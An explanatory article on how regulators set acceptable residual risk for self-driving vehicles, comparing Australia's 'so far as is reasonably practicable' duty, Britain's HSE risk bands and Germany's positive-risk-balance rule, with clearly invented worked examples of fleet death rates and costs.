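# How regulators decide how much risk from self-driving vehicles is acceptable

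## Residual risk and the three ways of judging it

A self-driving vehicle can travel on roads without a person steering, braking or watching the road. The most familiar kind is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers through city streets. Others haul goods between depots or park themselves in garages. These vehicles sometimes injure or kill people in crashes. Human drivers do too, so self-driving vehicles replace one source of danger with another. Before a vehicle goes on the road, someone has to decide how much danger may remain.

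Who judges the residual risk depends on where the vehicle is sold. In the European Union, a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before its manufacturer can sell it, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, 2025). In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

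European and UN rules both require vehicles to be free of "unreasonable risk". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo, notes that US law does too. How much risk is acceptable therefore depends almost entirely on what "unreasonable" means.

### The system and its limits

Engineers and lawyers call the technology that drives a self-driving vehicle an automated driving system (ADS). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of such systems in the EU, defines an ADS as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis in a specific operational design domain. The dynamic driving task includes what a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, spotting a cyclist, choosing a gap in traffic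 or signalling a turn, but not picking the destination.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and times of day for which the developer designed the ADS. A robotaxi might have an ODD of one city's surface streets, at up to 45 mph, in anything but snow. The ODD matters a great deal for risk, because a developer can lower a fleet's crash rate by improving the driving or simply by dropping the hardest roads. A crash rate means little without the ODD it came from. (The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) rewrote several neighbouring definitions but left those of ADS and ODD alone.)

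Nobody had to define an acceptable level of risk for driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) explains that as long as a person can overrule the machine, that person's driving ability serves as a proxy for the risk society already accepts. An automated driving system (ADS) has no such person to overrule it, so someone has to state the acceptable level explicitly.

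### Why some risk remains

Nolte and colleagues give two reasons why nobody can build a vehicle that never hurts anyone. First, traffic is an open world, in which developers cannot foresee every situation or work out the right response to it in advance. Second, too much caution makes a vehicle less useful. A car that slowed to walking pace near every pedestrian would rarely hit anyone, but few people would want to ride in it.

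Some of the risk comes from broken parts, such as a dead sensor. Crashes in which every component works as intended are harder to deal with. They can happen because the specification overlooked a situation or because the sensors were never good enough for it.

Safety measures bring risks of their own. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) examine automatic emergency braking, which is meant to prevent rear-end collisions. The system sometimes brakes when there is no hazard, and the vehicle behind may then hit the braking car.

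In everyday English "safe" means out of danger, but engineers use it in the weaker sense of free from unreasonable risk. Nolte and colleagues warn that a law based on the everyday meaning would leave developers unsure of their legal position and could, at worst, keep automated vehicles off the road.

### From risk to safety case

Risk, in the engineering standards, is the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to turn this into a figure for a whole ODD. For each traffic scenario, an analyst multiplies three things and then adds up the products:

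risk = sum over all scenarios of (exposure × crash probability × consequence)

Exposure is how often the vehicles meet the scenario. As an invented example, suppose a fleet makes 2 million left turns a year across oncoming traffic, one in 10 million of these turns ends in a crash, and one in ten of those crashes kills someone. These turns then contribute 2,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/10 = 0.02 deaths a year.

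Assessing risk involves choosing which consequences to count. The standards focus on physical injury, but Nolte and colleagues would also count damage to other things people value, such as mobility and legality, as harm.

A total can also hide danger in particular situations. Betschinske and colleagues separate macroscopic risk, the average harm that a technology does to society, from microscopic risk, the danger in a single scenario. A fleet could have a very low average risk and still be dangerous around stopped fire engines. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* that a developer needs evidence about both kinds of risk. They add that a full numerical total across all sources of harm is not yet achievable. Waymo's own review uses twelve criteria, which range from cybersecurity to behaviour near cyclists and pedestrians, and the company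 does not combine them into one score.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has taken all the chosen safety measures. Unreasonable risk is risk above what the law tolerates, but what counts as unreasonable varies. In ISO 26262, the main international standard on electronic failures in cars, it is defined in terms of "valid societal moral concepts", while the EU regulation defines it by comparison with manual driving, and neither definition includes a number.

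The acceptance criterion is the stated level or condition that residual risk must meet before anyone may deploy the vehicle. Engineers also need a validation target, which is a test result that would show that the vehicle meets the criterion.

ISO 21448, a companion standard for hazards that arise without any fault, uses emergency braking as its example, and Betschinske and colleagues retrace the steps. Dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year gives the average distance between such collisions under human driving. False braking must not happen more often than these collisions do. The validation target is a distance of real-world test driving long enough to show statistically that the braking system stays within this limit.

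An ADS has too many hazards for one test of this sort to be enough. Developers therefore assemble a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One claim might be that a robotaxi yields to pedestrians at night. The evidence could be track tests and simulations, and for the argument, the developer would have to explain why those tests resemble the conditions the vehicle will face at night.

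Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*, stress that judging a vehicle "safe enough" takes an argument and not just a number. People who make such arguments usually want them to succeed, and Favarò and colleagues concede in their 2023 paper that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. They offer publication of Waymo's method as a partial remedy.

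### Three tests

A regulator who approves a vehicle accepts its residual risk. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Risk acceptance*, guidance from the University of York, some regulatory regimes have a clear criterion for accepting this risk, and others may need a more ad hoc justification. ISO 21448 lists several possible criteria, including ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) and positive risk balance. A third way to judge the risk is cost-benefit analysis, which comes from economics.

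ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The comparison is with what else the company could do, so a good safety record does not by itself end the matter. (Some statutes use the closely related wording "so far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP.)

Positive risk balance requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than human driving would in comparable conditions. Applying it takes a human benchmark, meaning the crash rate or behaviour of the human drivers the ADS is compared with.

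The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $140 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, the VSL is $14 million. Economists estimate the VSL from people's choices about small risks. An agency can then compare the cost of a safety measure with the dollar value of the deaths it is expected to prevent.

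### Equal averages, different worst cases

If average harm is the only input, none of these tests can distinguish a small accident from a much less likely but larger one. Suppose a developer must choose between two versions of its driving software. Version A has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a single crash that kills one person. Version B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that affects many vehicles at once and kills 100 people. Both versions cause an average of 0.1 deaths a year.

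A decision-maker who cares only about averages has no reason to prefer either version. One who dreads disasters will choose A, and can express how strong that dread is by counting an event that kills *n* people as *n* to the power *k*. With *k* = 1, both versions score 0.1. With *k* = 2, version A still scores 0.1, but version B scores 0.001 × 100² = 10, a hundred times worse.

The case for version A is not conclusive, because version B is more likely to go ten years without killing anyone. The chance is 99 percent for B and about 35 percent for A, so a company that wanted above all to keep deaths out of the news for a decade might well pick B.

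These decision-makers differ in their risk attitude, which is how much weight they give to rare, severe or unevenly shared harm beyond its average size. Uneven sharing matters even when the worst cases are equally severe. For example, two fleets might cause the same number of deaths, all in crashes that kill one person, but one fleet's victims might be spread across all road users while the other's are almost all cyclists.

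van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, take a definite position here, in a paper about autonomous robots in general. A low probability, they hold, does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, while a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects stay contained and people can easily repair them. Salem and colleagues are more reserved. How society handles different combinations of risk is, for them, still an open question.

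### What people accept and what is acceptable

Van Lier and colleagues distinguish social acceptance from ethical acceptability, terms they borrow from the philosopher Behnam Taebi. Social acceptance is a factual matter of whether people tolerate a risk, and surveys, ridership figures and elections all provide evidence about it. Ethical acceptability concerns whether people should have to tolerate the risk.

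People may accept a technology only because they lack information about it or have no realistic alternative, so majority support does not show that the risk is acceptable. To judge that, van Lier and colleagues would also ask who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. Passengers at least choose to ride in a robotaxi, whereas pedestrians are exposed to the risk without choosing it and may never ride in one.

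People can also reject a risk even when someone could justify it to them. Nolte and colleagues observe that the public tolerates certain risks when it sees enough benefit, and that its willingness to do so can depend on how professionals talk about the danger. Better publicity might therefore raise acceptance without making the vehicles safer.

ISO 26262's phrase "valid societal moral concepts" combines two ideas a little awkwardly. "Societal" suggests what people actually believe, while "valid" suggests a standard that those beliefs might fail to meet.

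### An invented fleet

The tests are easier to compare with a hypothetical example, in which a robotaxi fleet drives 100 million miles a year within its ODD and its operator could buy a sensor upgrade. Every figure in the table is invented.

| Invented quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Distance per year | 100 million miles |
| Average speed | 25 mph |
| Driving time per year | 4 million hours |
| Deaths human drivers would cause over that distance | 1.2 |
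| Deaths the fleet causes | 0.6 |
| Deaths the fleet would cause with the sensor upgrade | 0.5 |
| Cost of the upgrade | $2 million a year |
| Value of one statistical life | $14 million |

Risk can also be stated per hour of driving, with driving time calculated as distance divided by speed. The fleet causes 0.15 deaths per million hours, human drivers would cause 0.3, and the upgraded fleet would cause 0.125.

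The figure of 0.6 deaths a year is a long-run average, equal to six deaths in ten years. If fatal crashes happen independently, at a steady rate, and kill one person each, this fleet has about a 55 percent chance of getting through any given year without a death. Human drivers covering the same distance would have about a 30 percent chance, so one year without a death is weak evidence that the fleet is safer than they are.

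The example also leaves out injuries, property damage, the identity of the victims and any new hazard the extra sensor might introduce. It treats the total as known, although Waymo's engineers do not think anyone can yet calculate it in full. But it does include the figures needed for each test. Positive risk balance uses the 1.2 and the 0.6. ALARP depends on the upgrade, which would prevent 0.1 expected deaths a year for $2 million, and a cost-benefit analysis uses those two figures and the $14 million.

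## Australia: reducing risk so far as is reasonably practicable

Australia intends to regulate self-driving vehicles with a test that comes from English mining law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner's widow sued after an underground road gave way and killed her husband. The Coal Board had shored up only about half of it. The law required mine owners to make such roads secure unless they could show that this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that shoring up every road in every mine would cost too much.

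The Court of Appeal found for the widow. Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Before any accident happens, an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble it would take to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

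This rule favours safety because an owner has to pay for a measure that costs a little more than it is worth, even though that measure would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### Three bands of risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law, later built the test into a wider scheme. That scheme, set out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), sorts risks by a person's chance of dying from them in a year. HSE treats "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP) as the same test.

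| Band | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million |

HSE would rule out an activity in the top band whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. In the middle band, it expects people to tolerate the risk for its benefits, provided the company has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable. In the bottom band, it seldom presses for further reductions, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable steps still applies. These limits are guidance and have no legal force of their own.

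HSE also suggests that an accident killing 50 or more people is unacceptable if the chance of it is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Version B of the hypothetical driving software, which has a rare fault that kills 100 people, would fail this test if the deaths count as a single accident. Version A would pass, although it causes the same average harm.

The band a robotaxi fleet falls into depends on whose risk one measures. If the invented fleet, with its 0.6 deaths a year, served a city of a million people and the risk were spread evenly, each resident's risk would be about 1 in 1.7 million a year, which is broadly acceptable. If all the victims were passengers and each car carried only one, someone who rode 10,000 miles a year would face a risk of about 1 in 17,000, which is in the tolerable band. With human drivers, whose death rate is twice the fleet's, the same traveller's risk would be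 about 1 in 8,300, which is over the limit for the public. HSE set these limits with industrial hazards in mind, and ordinary driving has never had to meet them.

### How much is gross?

HSE has not published a formula for "gross". Practitioners use a disproportion factor, which is the number of times its own benefit a measure can cost before a company may refuse it:

the company must adopt the measure if cost ≤ factor × benefit

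The usual figures come from HSE's submission to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. The submission suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public, a factor of 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high.

The sensor upgrade for the invented fleet costs $2 million a year and would prevent 0.1 expected deaths, worth $1.4 million at $14 million a life.

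| Disproportion factor | Most the operator must pay per year | Must it buy the upgrade? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.4 million | No |
| 2 | $2.8 million | Yes |
| 3 | $4.2 million | Yes |
| 10 | $14 million | Yes |

The operator would have to buy the upgrade at any factor above about 1.43. If the upgrade cost $5 million instead, the operator could refuse it at a factor of 3 but not at a factor of 4, and the case law doesn't establish which of those factors is right. The benefit is uncertain too. If the upgrade also prevented injuries worth $600,000 a year, the operator would have to buy it even at a factor of 1.

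HSE disregards a company's finances when it makes this comparison, so a struggling start-up has to meet the same standard as a rich competitor.

### A duty on the company behind the software

In Australia, the federal government (the Commonwealth) sets standards for new vehicles, while the states and territories register vehicles and write the road rules. The National Transport Commission, a statutory agency, proposes national reforms to the transport ministers of all these governments.

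In May 2018 the ministers agreed that a company, rather than the person inside, would be responsible for the driving whenever an ADS is engaged. The commission calls this company the automated driving system entity. In November the ministers agreed that the company would have to certify its own system against a list of safety criteria before selling it in Australia. They had not yet decided what duties the company would have to other road users once its vehicles were on the road.

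The National Transport Commission's *In-service safety for automated vehicles* (2020) compares four ways to fill this gap. Under option 1, each state and territory would keep its existing law. Under option 2, they would enforce their own new duties, based on a national model. Options 3 and 4 would create a single national regulator and a general safety duty, through Commonwealth law in option 3 and state and territory law in option 4. The commission recommended option 3. The consultancy PwC also recommended it in its cost-benefit analysis, mainly because it seemed least likely to delay the arrival of automated vehicles. That reason supports having one national law but has little bearing on how strict the duty should be.

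The commission preferred a broad duty to detailed rules because a company knows its own software better than a regulator, and because a duty covers hazards nobody has thought of yet. Australia already has similar duties for workplaces, railways, heavy vehicles and commercial vessels. The commission still wanted some fixed rules, since a general instruction to "drive safely" would not ensure that every vehicle stops at red lights.

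It drafted an illustrative version of the duty, under which the company must eliminate risks to safety so far as is reasonably practicable and minimise those it cannot eliminate. What is reasonably practicable depends on how likely the hazard is, how much harm it could do, what the company knows or ought to know about it, and whether suitable remedies exist. Cost is considered last, by asking whether it is "grossly disproportionate to the risk". The draft keeps the *Edwards* test almost unchanged but omits HSE's bands, so it sets no upper limit on risk and no level low enough to ignore.

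The qualification "so far as is reasonably practicable" also protects companies. The National Transport Commission's *A national in-service safety law for automated vehicles* (2021) explains that without the qualification, a company would commit an offence whenever any risk remained, however hard it had tried to remove it.

### Objections from industry and others

Most organisations that responded to the commission supported the duty. The Federal Chamber of Automotive Industries (FCAI), the car company GM Holden and the Truck Industry Council opposed it, generally because they thought it was too burdensome and that existing law was sufficient. FCAI and GM Holden cited consumer law and the federal vehicle standards.

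The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission disagreed that consumer law would be enough. It said that its powers over unsafe products mostly apply after a product has gone on sale, and that consumer law places no general duty on suppliers to make sure products are safe beforehand. This is a strong reply because the Commission is the agency that would have had to enforce the law.

The National Transport Commission responded to the complaint about burden by arguing that the practical steps would be much like those negligence law already requires, so the duty would burden only companies that would otherwise have operated unsafely. This argument is hard to reconcile with the draft, under which a company could decline a precaution only if the costs grossly outweighed the benefits. Negligence law requires reasonable care and has no such rule. At a factor of 2, the operator of the invented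 fleet would have to spend $600,000 a year more on the upgrade than it is worth, and could face prosecution for refusing.

FCAI (2021) later objected that the duty could not be independent of the condition of the road, since safety also depends on road authorities and other road users. The words "reasonably practicable" partly address this objection. A company can also exclude badly marked roads from its operational design domain, though that will not help when a road deteriorates without warning.

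The commission also wanted senior officers to exercise due diligence, meaning they would have to take reasonable steps to ensure that the company complies. The Australian Institute of Company Directors thought existing directors' duties were enough. The commission replied that directors owe those duties to the company, not to the people its vehicles might hit. It cited Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal, which such duties had failed to prevent.

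Local executives of a foreign company may have no say in how its software works, so in 2021 the National Transport Commission recommended a defence for those who reasonably rely on information from others. Queensland's transport department opposed this, arguing that it might discourage executives from using what influence they have.

The consumer regulator and the law firm Maurice Blackburn wanted the duty to let injured people sue a company for breaching it. The commission was not convinced in 2020. It said victims could already sue in negligence or under consumer law, and it deferred the question to a later stage of the work.

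### A law still in preparation

Ministers accepted the general safety duty and the national regulator in June 2020. In February 2022 they agreed to create both through a Commonwealth statute, the Automated Vehicle Safety Law. The National Transport Commission's *Automated vehicle safety reforms* (2024), a consultation paper written with the federal transport department, kept the wording "so far as is reasonably practicable" and applied the duty for as long as the company had committed to support the system.

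The timetable has slipped since then. In April 2025, *Insights on autonomous vehicles in Australia* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, gave 2026 as the expected date for the new law. According to the National Transport Commission, ministers agreed in November 2025 to conditionally allow automated vehicles in selected locations from 2027. The rest of the country is to follow "as soon as practical thereafter", according to the Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting's *ITMM communique 21 November 2025* (2025). In November 2026 the Australian Department of Infrastructure was still developing the law, and automated vehicles remained illegal on public roads outside trials.

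Tesla, which wants to run robotaxis in Australia, expects the law to start in 2029. Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026) reports that the company told a parliamentary inquiry that starting two years earlier would save hundreds of lives. Most of that saving would have to come well after 2029. A government forecast quoted in the 2024 consultation paper puts highly or fully automated models at only 2.6 percent of new passenger vehicles by 2030. But the general point is sound, because a duty on companies does not account for deaths that occur while governments are still writing it.

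If Tesla's date is right, the first commercial vehicles could arrive two years before the general safety duty takes effect. They would operate under whatever conditions governments set for the selected locations.

### When software changes every month

Driving software may change every month, and a precaution that was impossible in March can be routine by June. The commission's draft deals with this by tying the test to a date, requiring a company to do what is, "or was at a particular time", reasonably able to be done.

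A company therefore cannot rely on its original approval. The National Transport Commission says that the safety case a company submits before sale describes the system at one moment, while the company's duty becomes stricter as technology improves. It warns against letting the safety case become the default standard for meeting that duty.

HSE inspectors usually judge a company against established good practice in its industry and seldom need to calculate anything. Robotaxi companies have had only a few years to establish good practice, and they keep much of their software secret. The draft covers remedies that a company "ought reasonably to know" about, which presumably includes a method that a competitor has published, but it is harder to argue that a competitor's secret code is available.

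How quickly a risk can be reduced also affects what is reasonably practicable. Suppose the hypothetical upgrade were a software fix ready to install. Each month of further testing would then add about 0.008 expected deaths, valued at roughly $117,000. The extra month would be justified only if the harm it was expected to prevent from a faulty release exceeded the harm from the delay.

Fleet size also affects which software fixes a company must adopt, because the company pays to write a piece of code once, whereas it must buy sensors for every car. For example, a fix that costs $2 million a year to develop and maintain might prevent 0.02 deaths a year in a small fleet, worth $280,000, and 0.2 in a fleet ten times the size, worth $2.8 million. The large operator must adopt the fix at any factor of 1 or more, while the small one can refuse it at any factor up to 7, even though each company's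 cars pose the same danger to a pedestrian crossing the road.

The National Transport Commission also proposed in 2024 that companies should need the regulator's authorisation for any "significant" modification, meaning one that changes how or when the ADS performs the driving task. They could make minor changes, such as bug fixes, without it. An update that changes how a car chooses gaps in traffic would seem to count as significant. On a strict reading, a company might therefore have to wait for permission to make an improvement that the general duty requires. The commission would leave the exact list of significant changes to secondary legislation, which governments can amend more easily.

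### Proof and hindsight

In *Edwards* the mine owner had to prove gross disproportion, and Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 still puts that burden on the accused. Modern Australian workplace law generally puts it on the prosecution. In *Baiada Poultry v The Queen* (2012), the High Court of Australia set aside a company's conviction over a death during the loading of chickens, because the trial judge had not properly told the jury what the prosecution had to prove. The court added that an employer need not take every possible step.

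The commission's draft has no clause shifting the burden of proof to the company. If the final law has none either, the regulator will presumably have to prove that a reasonably practicable measure existed and that the company failed to take it. The burden of proof could matter more than the choice of disproportion factor, because a court might well be unable to say whether $2 million is grossly disproportionate to $1.4 million. That doubt would count against the operator in Britain but in its favour in Australia.

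The company would also hold most of the evidence, including the code, the test results and the cost estimates. The 2024 proposals would partly address this by requiring companies to log modifications and report significant safety incidents.

Courts would apply the test after a crash, when the hazard looks obvious, even though they must judge what the company could reasonably have done beforehand. A company's best protection is a dated record of the measures it considered and why it rejected them, but a jury would also see from that record that the company knew about the danger and had estimated the cost of removing it.

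The National Transport Commission expects courts to clarify the duty as they apply it to particular cases. In the meantime, companies would have to rely on guidance from the new regulator.

### Safer or less safe than a human driver

Under the draft's wording, a company could meet the general duty with vehicles that drive worse than people do. Suppose a fleet causes 2 deaths a year where human drivers would cause 1.2, and every remaining safety measure costs twenty times its benefit. The operator would not have to adopt any of these measures, because their costs are grossly disproportionate to their benefits. The fleet would probably also be within HSE's upper limit, if Australia had one, because 2 deaths a year in a city of a million people is an average annual risk of only 1 in 500,000.

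A regulator could argue that taking the vehicles off the road is a way to eliminate the risk. If human drivers then made the same trips, the change would save 0.8 lives a year, worth $11.2 million. At a factor of 2, the operator would have to stop if doing so cost it $22.4 million a year or less. A fleet that drives 100 million miles might well be worth more than that.

Other parts of the proposed law would make such a fleet harder to run. Its operator would have to meet the vehicle standards, obey traffic law and, so far as is reasonably practicable, stop any ADS it knew to be unsafe. The National Transport Commission also described the duty as no more than the law expects of human drivers, so it seems to have assumed that human driving would be the minimum standard, though it did not write that into the draft.

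A fleet can also fail the test even if it is much safer than human drivers. The invented fleet, for example, would fail at a factor of 2 if its operator refused the upgrade.

Britain, where the test began, has chosen a different standard for self-driving vehicles. The English and Scottish Law Commissions reviewed the law between 2018 and January 2022, and the UK government decided to compare the vehicles with a competent and careful human driver.

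## Germany: a positive risk balance against human drivers

German policy started from a comparison with human drivers, which the Australian draft leaves out. In 2016 the federal transport minister appointed a commission of fourteen people to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission, which included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out twenty rules.

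Under the Ethics Commission's rule 2, the state may license automated systems only if they are expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The Commission called this a positive balance of risks, and engineers now call it a positive risk balance. Once the balance is positive, technically unavoidable residual risk is no reason to keep the vehicles off the road (rule 3). If the vehicles would prevent harm, society may even have a duty to introduce them (rule 6). But the Commission's members did not think greater safety alone could justify forcing people to use them.

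The word "promises" in rule 2 means that regulators must judge a vehicle on its predicted safety, since nobody has crash records for a vehicle not yet on sale. The rule also does not specify how much safer the vehicles must be, which harms count, or which human drivers to compare them with.

### Trading one person's safety for another's

The Ethics Commission was stricter about software that chooses between people in a crash. Rule 7 requires a vehicle to damage property or hurt an animal if that prevents injury to a person. Rule 9 forbids choosing victims by age, sex or health, or offsetting one victim against another. Under the same rule, people who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice those who are not involved in creating them.

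The reasoning comes from a 2006 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. But the commission's members thought that a general program to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Before a crash, nobody knows who the victim will be, so everyone has a reason to want the program, including the person it harms. They compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects the population but injures a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

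They could not agree on what the software should do in a crash when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them. Some thought it reasonable to save as many people as possible. The report recommends further study.

### What German law took up

On 23 August 2017, the German government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. A law that took effect that June already allowed Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but sometimes ask the driver to take over. Driverless vehicles were not allowed until a 2021 law, which the government introduced as the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021).

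Parts of that bill closely followed rules 7 and 9. It required driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. But it did not explicitly ban offsetting victims against one another or sacrificing bystanders.

The bill did not require a positive risk balance either. Under it, the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants a permit once a vehicle meets a list of technical requirements and the manufacturer has formally declared that it does. The manufacturer must also assess the vehicle's risks and show how it has protected critical parts against them. None of these requirements involves a comparison with how often human drivers crash.

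For ordinary driving, the bill required the vehicle to obey traffic law by itself. If it could continue only by breaking that law, it had to put itself into a safe state. It could then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decided whether to allow it.

Few vehicles have tested these arrangements. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, neither Level 3 cars nor driverless vehicles had reached the market in significant numbers by May 2026. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had won approval for Level 3 systems, but early in 2026 both announced they would drop them, citing high costs and weak demand.

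### How to calculate the balance

To calculate a risk balance, an analyst multiplies crash frequency by severity for each traffic scenario and adds up the results, once for the ADS and once for human drivers. The balance is positive if the ADS has the lower total. The analyst must first make three choices, each of which can change the outcome.

One choice is how to measure harm. Suppose the invented fleet, which causes 0.6 deaths a year where human drivers would cause 1.2, also causes 13 serious injuries where they would cause 10. If a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death, the fleet's total harm is equivalent to 1.9 deaths and the human drivers' to 2.2, so the fleet passes. If it counts as a quarter of a death, the totals are 3.85 for the fleet and 3.7 for human drivers, so the fleet fails.

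The human benchmark is just as open to dispute. Average human driving includes driving while drunk, tired or distracted, so an ADS can beat the average and still drive worse than an attentive person. The comparison also depends on the human driver's car and the driving conditions. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe comparing a new automated vehicle on empty streets in fair weather with an average human driver in a 12-year-old car, on every kind of road and in snow.

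They also warn of what they call a risk subsidy. A company might fit its vehicles with automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and then add an ADS that causes some. The vehicles could still be safer than the average car on the road but more dangerous than the same vehicles driven by people. Comparing the ADS with human drivers of equally well-equipped cars would expose the problem.

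The third choice is which driving to count in the human benchmark. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. A robotaxi company that keeps to safe roads therefore needs to be compared with human drivers on those roads.

### BMW's method

Engineers at BMW turned rule 2 into a procedure for developing a car. They adapted an eight-step framework from European drug regulation, because drug companies also have to show that a product does more good than harm before they have much evidence from everyday use. They looked for a framework that leaves out the financial cost of accidents because they thought the Ethics Commission's report required this.

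| Step | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Describe the system, its ODD and the crashes it could affect | Company |
| Objectives | Define how much safer than human drivers it must be | Company |
| Alternatives | Describe traffic without the system | Company |
| Consequences | Compare crashes with and without it | Company |
| Trade-offs | Weigh its good effects against its bad ones | Company |
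| Uncertainty | Report doubts about the data and models | Company |
| Risk tolerance | Decide how much risk is acceptable | Authority |
| Linked decisions | Check consistency with past and future decisions | Authority |

The risk attitude belongs in the last two steps, which BMW's engineers left to the authority. The company still makes its own judgements when it weighs trade-offs, and the engineers suggest using an internal committee drawn from several departments for this.

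The work begins with a target. BMW's engineers measure safety as the average distance between collisions. For fatal collisions involving cars on German motorways, this figure ranged from 591 million to 782 million kilometres between 2015 and 2019. A company that used a single year could get an easy target or a hard one by luck, so the engineers average five years and add a margin:

target distance = average + 2 × standard deviation

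If the average were 680 million kilometres and the standard deviation 70 million, for example, the target would be 820 million, so the system would need to have about 17 percent fewer fatal collisions per kilometre than human drivers. The engineers recommend a further safety factor for uncertainty about things like sensor performance. Drug regulators use a factor of 10 for a similar purpose when setting doses.

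The benchmark includes some crashes outside the ODD. A system that never exceeds 130 km/h cannot crash at 180 km/h, so BMW's engineers count human drivers' high-speed crashes among those it could prevent. This is reasonable if the system replaces that driving, but if people who like to drive at 180 km/h switch it off, it gets credit for preventing crashes that still happen.

During development, engineers divide the target among traffic scenarios, so that lane changes, for instance, may cause only a certain number of crashes per hour of driving. They check progress in simulations, on test tracks and on public roads. Before the car goes on sale, they simulate traffic with and without the system, multiply the change in each type of crash by how often that type occurs, and add up the results.

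One published example is a hypothetical Level 3 motorway system that cannot change lanes. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the system brakes gently to a stop in its own lane. In simulation, it reduced the risk of a collision by 57.3 percent when another car cut in, but by 11.5 percent when it passed a motorway entrance. Emergency stops in which the driver did not take over increased the risk. At the end of a traffic jam, or with a pedestrian on the road, the system matched human drivers or did slightly worse, although its collisions with pedestrians were less severe. Other drivers also cut in more often because the system left larger gaps.

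Overall, the simulated system had 31.8 percent fewer crashes, so the engineers expected it to achieve a positive risk balance. That figure counts crashes of every severity equally. It also depends on a model of human driving that must be realistic both in ordinary traffic and in the second before a collision.

Road data could not soon replace the simulation. In another of BMW's examples, a company sells 5,000 cars a year and each drives itself for 5,000 km a year on motorways. After five years, these cars would have driven about 312 million kilometres, roughly half the distance human drivers cover on average between fatal collisions. BMW's engineers would therefore monitor near misses as well as crashes once cars are on sale, though they concede that nobody fully understands how the two are related.

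### A fleet that passes

The invented fleet passes the test easily, causing 0.6 deaths a year against 1.2 for human drivers. The sensor upgrade would reduce deaths to 0.5, but the fleet passes without it, so a positive risk balance doesn't require the operator to install it, even if it were free. The operator could also remove a sensor to save money, let deaths rise to 1.1 a year, and still pass. The Australian draft could require the operator to buy the upgrade.

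The Ethics Commission meant rule 2's comparison with human drivers to apply alongside other requirements. Rule 5 calls for technology that prevents accidents wherever this is practically possible, and rule 11 obliges companies to keep improving vehicles they have already delivered, where this is technically possible and reasonable. These rules come close to ALARP, though they have no gross disproportion test.

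### When the victims change

The total also says nothing about who dies. Suppose the fleet's deaths divide as follows.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Pedestrians | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The fleet still halves total deaths, but it makes the streets 25 percent deadlier for pedestrians. Reducing total harm while increasing the harm to one group is called risk transfer.

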